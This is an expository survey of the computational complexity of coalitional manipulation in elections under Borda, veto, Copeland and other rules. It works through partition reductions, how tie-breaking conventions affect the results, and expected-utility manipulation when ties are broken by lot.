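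Their best method, Average Fit, picks the candidate who needs the highest average score to fill its cap and gives that candidate the largest score that fits. They tested it on randomly generated elections with 4 to 128 candidates, looking for the smallest coalition that could make p win. When all rankings were equally likely, Average Fit found the minimum size in 99% of the 32,502 elections for which they knew that minimum, compared with 75% for Reverse. *New Approximation for Borda Coalitional Manipulation* describes a randomised method that is very likely to find suitable ballots when p can win by a large enough margin. This also suggests that the problem is hard mainly in close elections.

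Some restricted versions remain open. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules*, report a conjecture by Gustav Nordh that two manipulators have an efficient method whenever all the caps are different. The known hardness proof does not rule this out. Kanellopoulos, Mitropoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness, Tractability and Density Thresholds of finite Pinwheel Scheduling Variants* that the proof by Yu and colleagues relies heavily on repeated numbers, and that nobody has shown that the source problem stays NP-hard without them.

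Restricting the ballots can also make the problem easier. Ballots are *single-peaked* if the candidates can be placed on a line so that every voter has a favourite point on it and likes candidates less the further they are from that point in either direction. For such ballots, *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) reports an efficient method for one or two manipulators but lists the case of three or more as open. *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (2025) describes the complexity of Borda manipulation with such ballots as unresolved after more than a decade.

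## Weighted coalitions and the partition problem

The Borda reductions need a separate candidate for each number in the source list, so the number of candidates grows with the list. Because real elections often have only a few candidates, Conitzer and colleagues asked in 2007 whether manipulation can be hard when the number of candidates is small and fixed. They found that it can be hard with as few as three candidates, provided that votes are weighted. Most of their proofs start from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. An equal split easily leads to a tied election, so the tie-breaking rule matters here too.

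### Why the hardness needs weights

With few candidates, an unweighted coalition can try every combination of ballots, since only the number of members casting each ranking matters. Conitzer and colleagues bound the number of combinations for n voters and m candidates by (n + 1)^(m!). The exponent is 6 with three candidates and 24 with four, so the method runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of candidates but soon becomes impractical as that number grows.

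For some rules, manipulation is hard only when votes are weighted. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2016) show in *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* that the unweighted problem is easy for every scoring rule with a constant number of different point values, even when the number of candidates grows. Veto has only two values, 0 and 1, so the problem is easy for unweighted coalitions of any size, but with weights it is NP-complete for three candidates. The result does not cover Borda, which has m different values for m candidates.

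Besides shareholder meetings, weighted votes occur in parliaments where each party votes as a block. *Dichotomy for Voting Systems* (Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2005) adds that every county in New York State outside New York City once used weighted voting in its government.

### How many candidates it takes

Conitzer and colleagues found the exact number of candidates at which each of nine rules becomes hard for a weighted coalition to manipulate. The nine include plurality with runoff, which holds a second round between the two candidates with the most first-place votes, and the cup, a knockout tournament of pairwise contests. The cup's bracket is either known in advance or drawn at random after the votes are in.

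| Rule | Fewest candidates for NP-completeness (sole-winner goal) |
|---|---|
| Borda, veto, STV, plurality with runoff | 3 |
| Copeland with α = 1/2, maximin | 4 |
| Cup with a random bracket | 7 |
| Plurality, cup with a known bracket | never |

If a rule is hard to manipulate with some number of candidates, it is also hard to manipulate with more, because a reduction can add dummy candidates who have no chance of winning.

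For Copeland, maximin and the random cup, the problem is easy below the threshold because if any combination of ballots elects p, so does one in which all the manipulators cast the same ballot. The coalition can therefore act as a single voter with their combined weight, and only has to try each ranking once.

The proof for maximin with three candidates is short. Suppose p wins and every manipulator ranks p first. Then at least one rival, say a, does no better against p than against b. Otherwise, one of the rivals would have at least half the votes in its worst contest, and p would have less than half against that rival, so p would lose. If every manipulator now votes p > a > b, the scores of p and a stay the same and b's score cannot rise, so p still wins. The argument works whether the goal is to make p a co-winner or the sole winner.

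Later papers apply the same model to other rules. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) proves hardness for ranked pairs, a rule based on pairwise contests, for every fixed number of candidates that is at least five. Horn and colleagues prove hardness for the ballroom-dancing system with four candidates.

### The veto reduction

The *partition* problem is to decide, given a list of positive whole numbers that add up to 2K, whether some of them add up to exactly K. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 4, then K is 5 and the answer is yes, because 1 + 4 = 5. If the list is 1, 1, 4, then K is 3 and the answer is no, because 4 is too large and the two 1s add up to only 2. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that the problem is NP-complete.

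Such a list becomes a veto election with three candidates, p, a and b. Under veto, the candidate with the least weight of vetoes wins. One fixed voter of weight K vetoes p, and each number k in the list becomes a manipulator of weight k. A manipulator never gains by vetoing p, so each vetoes either a or b.

If ties go to p, then p wins exactly when a and b each receive vetoes of weight at least K. The manipulators have a total weight of 2K, so each rival must receive exactly K, which requires splitting the list into two parts with equal sums. With the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the manipulators of weight 1 and 4 can veto a, and those of weight 2 and 3 can veto b. All three candidates then have vetoes of weight 5, and p wins the tie. With the list 1, 1, 4, the most even split gives one rival vetoes of weight only 2, and that rival beats p, who has 3.

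Candidate p finishes with 2K points and each rival starts with K from the fixed voter, so each rival's cap is K. A manipulator who vetoes one rival gives the other a point for each unit of weight, so the coalition must give the rivals 2K points in total. The caps also add up to 2K, so the instance is tight.

### What happens when a rival wins the tie

If ties go against p, each rival needs vetoes of weight at least K + 1, and the manipulators do not have enough weight for both. They also fall short under a fixed order that puts just one rival above p, because that rival needs K + 1 and the other needs K, for a total of 2K + 1. The answer is therefore no for every list, including 1, 2, 3, 4, so it cannot be used to determine whether a partition exists.

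Lowering the fixed voter's weight to K − 1, much like the one-point repair for Borda, makes the reduction work if ties go against p, because each rival again needs a veto weight of K. But the new election gives wrong answers if ties go to p. For the list 1, 1, 4, the fixed voter has weight 2. If the two manipulators of weight 1 veto a and the one of weight 4 vetoes b, p ties with a at a veto weight of 2 and wins, although the list has no partition.

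The better repair is to double every manipulator's weight and give the fixed voter weight 2K − 1. For p to win, each rival must then receive at least 2K − 1 if ties go to p, and at least 2K if they go against p. Since the manipulators' weights are all even, no rival can receive exactly 2K − 1, so each must receive at least 2K under either rule. The manipulators' total weight is 4K, so they succeed exactly when they can split it evenly.

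| Manipulators' weights | Fixed veto against p | Can p win with 1, 2, 3, 4? | Can p win with 1, 1, 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the list | K | Yes if ties go to p, otherwise no | No |
| As in the list | K − 1 | Yes | Yes if ties go to p, otherwise no |
| Doubled | 2K − 1 | Yes | No |

Only the last row matches partition under both conventions. For 1, 2, 3, 4, the doubled weights are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the fixed voter has weight 9. Each rival can receive 10, so p wins alone. For 1, 1, 4, the doubled weights are 2, 2 and 8, and the fixed voter has weight 5. The most even split leaves one rival with 4, so p loses outright.

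In the doubled election, p's veto total is always odd and each rival's is always even, so p cannot tie with a rival however the manipulators vote. The reduction is therefore correct under any tie-breaking rule, including drawing lots or a rule that depends on the ballots.

Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm, in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?*, already used these weights in their first proof for veto. But they wrote the fixed vote as 2K − 1 separate voters, which Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra point out is technically an error. A partition instance lists its numbers in binary, so K can be exponentially larger than its written length, and an efficient reduction cannot produce that many ballots. Replacing the separate voters with a single heavy voter fixes the error.

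Partition is hard only when the numbers are very large. For small numbers, an algorithm can go through the list and record every total it can reach. If thirty shareholders have at most a million shares each, there are only about 30 million possible totals, which a computer can handle easily.

### Borda and the other scoring rules

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, assume for simplicity that ties go against the manipulators, and say that this assumption is easy to relax. Their Borda proof works under either tie-breaking rule. It reduces from the problem of partitioning a list of numbers with sum 2K into two parts with equal sums. There are 6K − 1 fixed voters for a > b > p and as many for b > a > p, and each number k in the list becomes a manipulator of weight 6k. When all the manipulators rank p first, p has 24K points and each rival starts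 with 18K − 3. For p to win, each rival can gain at most 6K + 3 points from the manipulators if ties go to p, and at most 6K + 2 if ties go against p. Each manipulator gives one rival a multiple of six points, so the limit is effectively 6K in both cases. The manipulators must give the two rivals 12K points in total, so p can win only if the list has such a partition.

For the weights 1, 2, 3, 4, p finishes with 120 points, while the rivals each start with 87 and finish with 117. The three-point margin makes p the sole winner, but it is too small to help the manipulators if they do not divide the weights evenly.

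Conitzer and colleagues extend the method to every three-candidate scoring rule except plurality. They first subtract a constant so that last place receives zero points, then scale the points so that second place receives at least two. In their construction, an even division leaves each rival one unit behind p. Any uneven division gives some rival at least two units more than an even one would, so that rival overtakes p rather than tying.

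### The Copeland exception

In a footnote, the 2007 paper names Theorem 7 as the only one whose proof depends on counting a tie as failure. That theorem concerns Copeland elections with four candidates, and its proof also uses partition. The fixed voters are:

- 2K + 2 voters for p > a > b > c;
- 2K + 2 voters for c > p > b > a;
- K + 1 voters for a > b > c > p;
- K + 1 voters for b > a > c > p.

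Among these voters, p beats a and b, a and b each beat c, and c beats p, all by a margin of 2K + 2. The manipulators have a combined weight of 2K, so they cannot change any of these results. Only the contest between a and b is still open, because the fixed voters divide equally on it. With half a point for a tied contest, the possible scores are:

| Contest between a and b | p | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
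| Tied | 2 | 1½ | 1½ | 1 |
| a wins | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b wins | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If p must win alone, the manipulators have to keep a and b tied, which requires dividing their weights equally. But p has the top score in every row, so if ties go to p, the answer is yes for every list, even one with no partition. The first veto election failed in the opposite way, because the answer became no for every list.

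Doubling the weights does not help here. It widens the margins in the pairwise contests, but candidate a still gets only one point for beating b. The proof needs a different set of fixed ballots.

Narodytska and Walsh (2014), in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*, give such a set for ties that go to p. They use K fixed votes for a > b > c > p and K for a > c > b > p, and the manipulators' weights again total 2K. The best p can do is tie all three of its contests, for a score of 1½. To bring a down to the same score, every manipulator must rank both b and c above a. Then b and c must also tie with each other, or one of them would outscore p, so the manipulators must divide their weights equally between p > b > c > a and p > c > b > a. Narodytska and Walsh designed the proof for elections that allow incomplete rankings, but the successful ballots are complete, so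 it also covers elections that require complete rankings.

This election would not work for the sole-winner goal, because the six pairwise contests award six points in total, an average of 1½ per candidate, and p cannot score above that average, as a sole winner must. Each of the two reductions is correct under only one convention, but together they show that four-candidate Copeland is NP-complete under both.

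The tie in Theorem 7 also complicates a later part of the 2007 paper, about a single unweighted manipulator who is uncertain how others will vote. Conitzer and colleagues replace each vote of weight k with k voters who are certain to vote alike, and add the manipulator. Their reductions for Borda, veto, STV and maximin never leave p tied for first, so they can multiply all the other weights until the manipulator's one vote has no effect, and the hardness carries over. For Copeland, a failed manipulation can leave p tied, so one extra vote could decide the election. The paper therefore uses a separate argument, which relies on partition staying hard when one of the numbers is 1.

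The proof that three-candidate Copeland is easy (Theorem 3) also assumes that a tie is a failure, which the footnote does not mention. In *Copeland Voting*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2008) prove that the same problem is NP-complete for the co-winner goal, so Copeland becomes hard at three candidates instead of four.

### The dichotomy for scoring rules

Scoring rules show no such split between the two goals. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra prove that, for weighted coalitions, the problem under any scoring rule with points α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ αₘ is easy if α₂ = α₃ = … = αₘ and NP-complete otherwise. They call the property that makes it NP-complete "diversity of dislike", meaning that the rule gives at least two different values to the candidates a voter does not put first.

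The easy rules are plurality, rules equivalent to it, and rules under which all candidates always tie. For example, the points 5, 2, 2 are equivalent to plurality because subtracting 2 from each and dividing by 3 gives 1, 0, 0. Under all of these rules, the manipulators can do no better than rank p first, and the order of the others makes no difference. Veto is the same as plurality with two candidates, but with three it is hard because it gives different points, 1 and 0, to the two candidates below the top.

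The classification holds for both goals because a single reduction proves two statements:

- if the list has a partition, the manipulators can make p the *only* winner;
- if the manipulators can make p *a* winner, even in a tie, the list has a partition.

A sole winner is also a co-winner, so the two statements together cover both goals. The construction leaves a and b one unit behind p when a partition exists and lets the manipulators raise a rival only in steps of at least two units, as in the doubled veto election. (If exactly two places on the ballot earn nothing, the steps are three units.)

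With more than three candidates, the reduction also has to control where the manipulators rank the other candidates. Under 2-approval with four candidates, a manipulator gives one point to p and one to someone else. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra add a candidate c whose score from the fixed votes is so high that any further point would put it ahead of p, so the second point must go to a or b. Under veto with four candidates, they add a candidate d who is so far behind that every manipulator can safely give it a point, so each manipulator still has to veto either a or b. Combining the two kinds of extra candidate handles any scoring rule that satisfies the condition.

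The result extends to families of rules that cover every number of candidates, such as Borda. A family is hard if its rule for even one value of m satisfies the condition. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor conjecture that there is no such dichotomy for manipulating unweighted scoring rules.

### How often the weights are hard to balance

Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, shows that algorithms for partition can also solve any three-candidate veto election. Let the fixed vetoes against a, b and p have weights A, B and P, and let the manipulators' total weight be W. If ties go to p, the manipulators succeed exactly when they can divide their weights, together with the extra number |A − B|, into two groups whose totals differ by at most

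A + B − 2P + W.

In the original veto reduction, A and B are 0, P is K and W is 2K, so the permitted difference is zero. Walsh says that the assumption about ties is easy to relax. For whole-number weights, relaxing it lowers the permitted difference by only two. This hardly matters when the permitted difference is large, but it makes success impossible in the original reduction.

Walsh generated 10,000 elections for each setting, in which the fixed voters chose their vetoes at random, and solved them with an efficient partition algorithm. The algorithm needed very little search, even when the coalition was just large enough to have a realistic chance of changing the result. Walsh argues heuristically that this is because, once a coalition is that large, random differences between the candidates' scores are usually too big for an exact balance of weights to matter.

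Hard cases did appear in what Walsh calls a "hung" election, where every fixed voter vetoes p and the manipulators have exactly twice the fixed voters' weight. This is the same tight election used in the veto reduction. The search needed much more computation when the manipulators' weights had about as many binary digits as there were manipulators.

Even there, one fixed voter with a random veto made the problem easy again, as long as the voter's weight was similar to a manipulator's. This can happen because, in the formula, a veto of weight x against a rival raises the permitted difference from zero to x, so the manipulators no longer need an exact division. If the veto is against p instead, the permitted difference becomes negative and p cannot win.

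## Copeland elections with three candidates

For scoring rules, changing the weights or the fixed ballots adapts the hardness proof from one treatment of final ties to the other. No such change works for Copeland with three candidates. If each candidate in a tied head-to-head contest earns half a point, as is usual, the weighted coalition's manipulation problem is NP-complete when ties for first place go to p and easy when they go against p.

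### Tied contests and ties for first place

Under Copeland, a candidate gets one point for each pairwise contest it wins and α points for each it ties, where α is a number from 0 to 1. An election can have tied contests without a tie for first place, or the reverse. If two voters cast the ballots p > a > b and p > b > a, then a and b tie their contest, but p beats both and wins alone. In the earlier three-ballot cycle, every contest has a winner, but all three candidates tie for first place.

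Researchers use different values of α. Faliszewski and colleagues think Copeland intended α = 1/2, though they could not find a copy of his 1951 manuscript to check. Some papers use the name "Copeland" for α = 0, and the version with α = 1 is often named after the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull. The complexity of manipulation differs between these versions.

### An election that encodes partition

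Faliszewski and colleagues left their hardness proof for the co-winner goal out of the printed paper for lack of space. A simplified form of an election from *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2015) is enough to prove the result.

Each number in a list of positive whole numbers that add up to 2K is the weight of one manipulator. Two fixed voters each have weight K, and one votes a > b > p while the other votes b > a > p. The manipulators can all rank p first, since moving p up a ballot can only help p and does not affect the contest between a and b. Then p ties with both a and b, with a weight of 2K on each side. The two fixed voters cancel out between a and b, so the manipulators decide that contest.

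| Contest between a and b | p | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 2α | 2α | 2α |
| a wins | 2α | 1 + α | α |
| b wins | 2α | α | 1 + α |

If α is below 1, then 1 + α is more than 2α, so p shares first place only if a and b tie. For a and b to tie, manipulators with a total weight of K must vote p > a > b and the rest must vote p > b > a, which is possible only if the list splits into two parts of equal weight. With the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, the manipulators of weight 1 and 4 can vote one way and those of weight 2 and 3 the other. Every contest then ends 10–10 and all three candidates tie. Under a uniform lot, p would win with probability 1/3. With the weights 1, 1 and 4, the manipulator of weight 4 outweighs the other two, so whichever rival it ranks higher finishes ahead of p.

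Each rival already has α points from its contest with p, so it can gain at most α from the remaining contest without overtaking p. The two rivals must therefore tie, which gives each of them exactly α, because a win would give one of them more. As in the tight Borda elections, p can tie for first place but cannot win alone.

A tied contest awards 2α points in total and any other contest awards 1, so the sum of the caps is less informative here than under Borda, where the total is fixed. With α = 3/4, the caps add up to 1½, which is more than the single point for a win, but neither rival can receive the whole point without exceeding its cap.

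If α = 1, a tie earns as many points as a win. Then p shares first place no matter how the manipulators vote, and the answer is yes for every list.

### Holding back one rival or both

We can see why the sole-winner goal is easier by going through every result p might have. Once all the manipulators rank p first, the results of p's contests are fixed, and only the contest between a and b depends on the rest of their ballots. The following table assumes that α is strictly between 0 and 1 and omits cases that follow from swapping a and b.

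| p's contests | p's score | p is a co-winner | p is the sole winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats both rivals | 2 | Always | Always |
| Beats a, ties b | 1 + α | Always | If b does not beat a |
| Beats a, loses to b | 1 | If a beats b | Never |
| Ties both | 2α | If a and b tie | Never |
| Loses to one, ties the other | α | Never | Never |
| Loses to both | 0 | Never | Never |

When p beats a and ties b, p fails to win alone only if b also beats a. The manipulators should therefore all vote p > a > b, because any weight on p > b > a helps b against a. The same ballot is best when p beats a and loses to b.

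The manipulators need to divide their weight only when their preferred candidate p ties both rivals, a and b. They must then keep either rival from beating the other, and ranking one lower on a ballot helps the other. Since p cannot be the sole winner after tying both rivals, a coalition with the sole-winner goal can ignore this case. It only has to check whether p wins when all its members vote p > a > b or when they all vote p > b > a. If neither works, no other combination of ballots does, so these two checks are enough for a coalition of any size.

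This argument fails at α = 0. If p beats a and ties b, p scores only 1, and either rival can match that by beating the other. To win alone, p then needs a and b to tie. Faliszewski and colleagues use this in a reduction with two fixed voters of weight K, one voting a > p > b and the other b > a > p. When the manipulators, whose total weight is 2K, rank p first, p beats b and ties a. If they split their weight evenly between a > b and b > a, p scores 1 and both rivals score 0. Otherwise, one rival also scores 1.

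The same election is easy to manipulate when α = 1/2. If every manipulator votes p > b > a, then p scores 1½, b scores 1 and a scores ½, so p wins alone whether or not the list has a partition. The half point for tying with a puts p ahead of b, so the manipulators no longer need to stop b from beating a.

At α = 1, making p a co-winner also becomes easy. Tying both rivals gives p 2 points, which no candidate can exceed. If p scores only 1, it has lost to one rival, say a, which gets a point for that win. The manipulators should then all vote p > b > a, and p is a co-winner if this keeps both rivals at 1 point.

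### The classification for three candidates

| Goal | α = 0 | 0 < α < 1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-winner | NP-complete | NP-complete | Easy |
| Sole winner | NP-complete | Easy | Easy |

Faliszewski and colleagues give these entries, and the case analysis above confirms them. *Manipulation with Bounded Single-Peaked Width* (Yang, 2015) compiles the known results for weighted coalitions under Borda, maximin and Copeland. Among these results, the two goals differ only for three-candidate Copeland with α strictly between 0 and 1. With four or more candidates, Copeland manipulation is hard for both goals whenever α is below 1. When α = 1, it is easy for four candidates, and Yang lists the problem as open for five or more.

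The middle column also covers fixed tie-breaking orders, of which there are six for three candidates. The two orders with p at the top are equivalent to the co-winner goal, so manipulation is hard under them. The two with p at the bottom are equivalent to the sole-winner goal, so manipulation is easy. It is also easy under the two with p in the middle. Suppose the order is a, p, b. If p ties both rivals, it cannot win, because even an exact three-way tie elects a. In every other case, the manipulators need to hold back at most one rival and can all vote alike.

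*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* measures vulnerability to manipulation rather than its complexity. With three candidates, the paper's threshold for coalition manipulation also depends on final ties and can lie anywhere from 0 to 1/4.

### Where the earlier theorem depends on ties

Theorem 3 of Conitzer and colleagues gives the easy entry for α = 1/2. They score a contest +1, 0 or −1 for a win, tie or loss, which produces the same ranking as 1, ½ and 0. Their proof has four cases. In the first, p beats both rivals. In the second and third, p beats one and ties the other, and the manipulators all rank the tied rival last. In the fourth, p scores 0 or less, and they conclude that p cannot be guaranteed to win.

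The last step depends on counting a tie as failure. The three scores always add up to zero on this scale, so a candidate with a score of 0 cannot win alone but can tie with both rivals. The fourth case therefore includes the election that encodes partition, and all the difficulty for the co-winner goal comes from this case.

The footnote that mentions only the four-candidate Copeland proof should therefore have included this one. The theorem itself is correct for the goal Conitzer and colleagues chose.

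### Why rescaling cannot repair the reduction

Doubling the weights fixed the veto reduction, but it does not help here, because a Copeland score depends only on who wins each contest, not on the margin. In the partition election, as in the four-candidate one, doubling leaves every score unchanged, so p can still do no better than tie.

Suppose we double the weights and add one fixed voter of weight 1. If the original weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, each of p's contests is tied at 20–20 before the new vote is counted. If the new voter ranks p first, p beats both rivals by 21–20 and wins alone, however the manipulators divide. If the new voter votes a > p > b, p loses to a, so a has at least as many points as p and p cannot win alone. In both cases, whether p can win alone does not depend on whether the weights balance.

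No other set of fixed ballots will make the reduction from partition work either, unless P = NP. For α strictly between 0 and 1, the two-count method efficiently solves every three-candidate election for the sole-winner goal, so an efficient reduction from partition to these elections would give an efficient way to solve partition. In the four-candidate case, the failure of one reduction did not rule out others.

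### Two manipulators without weights

Without weights, the problem can be hard only if the number of candidates grows. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that the unweighted problem is NP-complete for just two manipulators if α is any rational number strictly between 0 and 1 except 1/2. Their 2008 proof, which appeared three years before the Borda proofs, was the first to show that a rule known to be easy for one manipulator could be hard for a fixed number of unweighted manipulators.

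With an even number of fixed voters, two manipulators can change only contests that are tied or decided by two votes. If they rank a pair of candidates the same way, they can turn a two-vote loss into a tie or a tie into a win; otherwise, their votes cancel out. When a win becomes a tie, the former winner loses 1 − α points and the other candidate gains α.

For α below 1/2, the proof reduces from *exact cover*, the problem of deciding whether, given 3k objects and n triples of them, some k of the triples contain every object exactly once. Each triple becomes a candidate who starts 3 − 3α points above p's final score. This candidate beats six others by two votes each, three representing its objects and three auxiliary. At least three of those wins must become ties to bring it down to p's score.

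Each object's candidate has a cap of α, so it can take only one tie. The auxiliary candidates must pass on what they gain to a "counter" candidate, whose cap is (n − k)α, so at most n − k triples can use auxiliary candidates. At least k triples must therefore each tie with all three of their own objects. Since no object can take two ties, exactly k triples do so, and they form an exact cover.

For α above 1/2, a tie gives one candidate more than it takes from the other, so the caps work differently. In this case, the proof reduces from a logic problem in which exactly one variable in each clause must be true. If that problem has a solution, all the main candidates finish with the same score as p.

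Neither proof covers α = 1/2, where the gain from a tie equals the loss. The ends of the range are difficult for other reasons. At α = 1 the winner loses nothing when its win becomes a tie, and at α = 0 the other candidate gains nothing. According to Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved in a 2010 follow-up paper that the problem is also NP-complete for α = 0 and α = 1.

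The case of 1/2, the most familiar version of the rule, still appears to be open. Yang described it as open for both goals in 2015. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2016) also omits it from the known hardness results, as does its 2018 revision.

Suppose voters can decide each pair of candidates separately, even if this produces a cycle such as a over b, b over c and c over a. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra report that the unweighted problem is then easy for α = 0, 1/2 and 1 but stays NP-complete for the other values. At 1/2 every contest is worth exactly one point in total, so the manipulators only have to direct those points to candidates with room under their caps, and standard network-flow algorithms do this efficiently. A hardness proof for 1/2 would therefore have to use the fact that real ballots are rankings. This is not a reason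 to expect the problem to be easy, since the hardness proofs for 0 and 1 had to use that fact too.

### Ballots that contain ties

Some elections let a voter rank two candidates equally, and the simplest partition reduction fails with this third kind of tie. In the original election, the fixed voters leave a and b tied. If every manipulator votes p > a ~ b, with p first and a and b equal, then a and b stay tied and p is a co-winner whether or not the list has a partition. Narodytska and Walsh conjectured that the three-candidate problem is still NP-hard when voters can leave candidates unranked.

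Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra prove this using fixed votes that put a ahead of b. They reduce from a variant of partition with even numbers and an even target D, which asks whether the numbers can be divided into groups A, B and C so that A's total exceeds B's by exactly D. If the numbers add up to 2K, one fixed voter of weight K + D/2 votes a > b > p and another of weight K − D/2 votes b > a > p. As before, p ties both rivals if every manipulator ranks it first, but a leads b by D. The manipulators have to cancel that lead exactly, so group A votes p > b > a, group B votes p > a > b, and group C ranks p first and a and b equally.

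Suppose the manipulators' weights are 2, 6 and 6, and D is 4. The fixed voters then have weights 9 and 5. One manipulator of weight 6 votes p > b > a, the one of weight 2 votes p > a > b, and the other ranks a and b equally. The contest between a and b ends 11–11, and p is a co-winner. If only complete rankings were allowed, the manipulators ranking a above b would need a total weight of exactly 5, which is impossible because all the manipulators' weights are even. Allowing ties therefore changes the answer for this election from no to yes, although the problem remains NP-complete.

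To show that the variant is hard, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra replace each number in an ordinary partition list with a pair of numbers. Both numbers in a pair have a 1 in the same base-4 digit, which no other pair uses, and only one of them also carries the original number in its higher digits. The target has a 1 in each of those shared digits. To match it, A must contain exactly one number from each pair, and B must be empty. For the higher digits to match too, the original numbers in A must add up to half the total. The leftover numbers go in C, so the option of ranking rivals equally no longer avoids the partition problem.

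Every result in the three-candidate table still holds, including the hardness of the sole-winner case at α = 0. Menon and Larson, in *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots* (2015), independently proved the co-winner result for ballots that leave the lowest candidates unranked. They also showed that the weighted problem becomes easy under maximin with such ballots, because the manipulators can do no better than rank p alone, which gives no rival any support against another. Under Copeland, ranking p alone may leave one rival with a win over the other that the manipulators needed to turn into a tie.

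For two unweighted manipulators, allowing ties within ballots does not change which contests they can win, lose or tie. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra show how to convert any two ballots with ties into complete rankings that have the same combined effect. If only one ballot ranks two candidates equally, its replacement can use the other ballot's order for them. If both do, the new ballots can put the two candidates in opposite orders. The known hardness results for two manipulators therefore also hold when ballots may contain ties, again except when a tied contest is worth 1/2 point.

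Equal rankings can also make an easy problem hard. One example is a weighted Borda election with three candidates and single-peaked ballots, where p stands between a and b on the line. No complete ballot puts p last, so p starts with at least an average score and at most one rival can be ahead of it. The manipulators all rank that rival last, so their votes are easy to work out.

The next case allows ties for the lower places and gives tied candidates the points for the highest place they share. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra use two fixed voters of weight 3K, one voting a > p ~ b and the other b > p ~ a, which gives p 6K points and each rival 9K. Manipulators with a total weight of 2K can bring p to 10K, so each rival can gain at most K more points without passing p. A ballot of p > a ~ b would give both rivals a point for each unit of weight, so the manipulators have to use complete rankings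 and split their weight evenly between p > a > b and p > b > a. As in the Copeland election, they have to keep two rivals from passing p instead of one, and p can win only if ties go to p.

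## Choosing the winner by lot among tied candidates

A fixed order settles every tie before anyone votes, but in practice organisers often toss a coin or draw a name. Obraztsova and colleagues describe this as perhaps the most common way to break a tie. When each tied candidate is equally likely to be drawn, p's chance of winning a tie depends on how many rivals share first place. For a single manipulator, maximin and Copeland are easy to manipulate under every fixed order, but the problem becomes NP-complete when ties are broken by such a lot. Every scoring rule remains easy to manipulate.

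### Why a ranking is not enough

Suppose a Borda election has two voters. The fixed ballot is c > b > a, and the manipulator's true ranking is a > b > c. If the manipulator votes honestly, all three candidates tie with 2 points. Voting b > a > c instead gives b 3 points, c 2 and a 1, so b wins alone.

Under a fixed order, the manipulator's ranking is enough to choose between these ballots. If the order puts a first, the honest ballot elects a and is better. If it puts c first, the honest ballot elects c, so the manipulator should lie and get b. When the tie is broken by lot, the honest ballot gives each candidate a one-third chance, while the lie elects b for certain, and the ranking a > b > c is not enough to determine which of these the manipulator prefers.

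We therefore need a number for each candidate, called its utility. Suppose a is worth 10 to the manipulator and c is worth 0. If b is worth 8, the three-way tie from an honest ballot is worth (10 + 8 + 0)/3 = 6 on average, so it is better to lie and elect b for certain. If b is worth 2, the tie is worth 4, so honesty is better. The two ballots are equally good when b is worth 5, which is also the average value of a two-way tie between a and c. The values match because the ballots lead to different winners only when the three-way tie would elect a or c.

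In general, if u(c) is the utility of candidate c and S is the set of tied winners, the manipulator's *expected utility* is the average over the tied set:

u(S) = (1/|S|) × (the sum of u(c) over all c in S).

This assumes that the manipulator is risk-neutral, so that the utilities reflect how they would choose between gambles. Obraztsova and Elkind define the manipulation problem as deciding whether, given the fixed ballots, the utilities and a number q, some ballot gives the manipulator an expected utility of at least q. Like the standard problem, this version is in NP whenever the tied winners are easy to compute.

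A manipulator who cares only about p can give p a utility of 1 and everyone else 0. The expected utility is then p's probability of winning, which is 1/|S| if p is in the tied set S and 0 otherwise. In the four-candidate Borda election that illustrated the greedy algorithm, p could at best tie with either a or b, so the highest expected utility is 1/2.

### An efficient method for scoring rules

Obraztsova and colleagues give an efficient method that works for every scoring rule and every choice of utilities. It starts from a base ballot that ranks the candidates from lowest fixed score to highest. Among candidates with equal fixed scores, those with higher utility come first. Let T be the highest total score under this ballot.

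No other ballot can bring the top score below T. If the candidate in place i of the base ballot finishes on T and another ballot ranks that candidate lower, then one of the first i places on the other ballot must go to a candidate who was below place i on the base ballot. This second candidate's fixed score is at least as high as the first's, and it now gets at least as many points as the first got from the base ballot, so it finishes on T or more.

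Instead of creating a tie above T, the manipulator can always do at least as well by making one of the tied candidates win alone. Suppose some ballot produces a tie at a score T′ above T. Let c be the tied candidate the manipulator likes best, and let j be c's place on that ballot. Swapping c with the candidate in place j on the base ballot raises c to T′ and leaves everyone else at T or below, so c wins alone. The tie was worth the average of the tied candidates' utilities, none of which is higher than c's, so the manipulator loses nothing.

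The manipulator therefore has two kinds of result to compare:

- *One candidate wins alone with more than T.* This is possible for exactly those candidates whose fixed score plus the points for first place exceeds T. The best option is the one with the highest utility.
- *The top score is T.* The method starts with the candidates who are on T under the base ballot and considers the others in order of falling utility. It adds a candidate if that candidate's utility is above the current average and a swap with someone outside the tied set would bring the candidate to exactly T. It stops at the first candidate whose utility is not above the average.

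For example, suppose seven candidates compete under 3-approval. Six fixed ballots give w 5 points, x, y and z 4 points each, and the other three candidates 1 point in total. The manipulator values x at 10, y at 6, z at 2 and everyone else at 0. The base ballot approves the other three candidates, so w wins alone with T = 5. Only w can exceed 5 points, so the manipulator can only bring x, y or z into a tie with w.

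| Approved, besides hopeless candidates | Tied for first place | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | w | 0 |
| x | w, x | 5 |
| x and y | w, x, y | 5⅓ |
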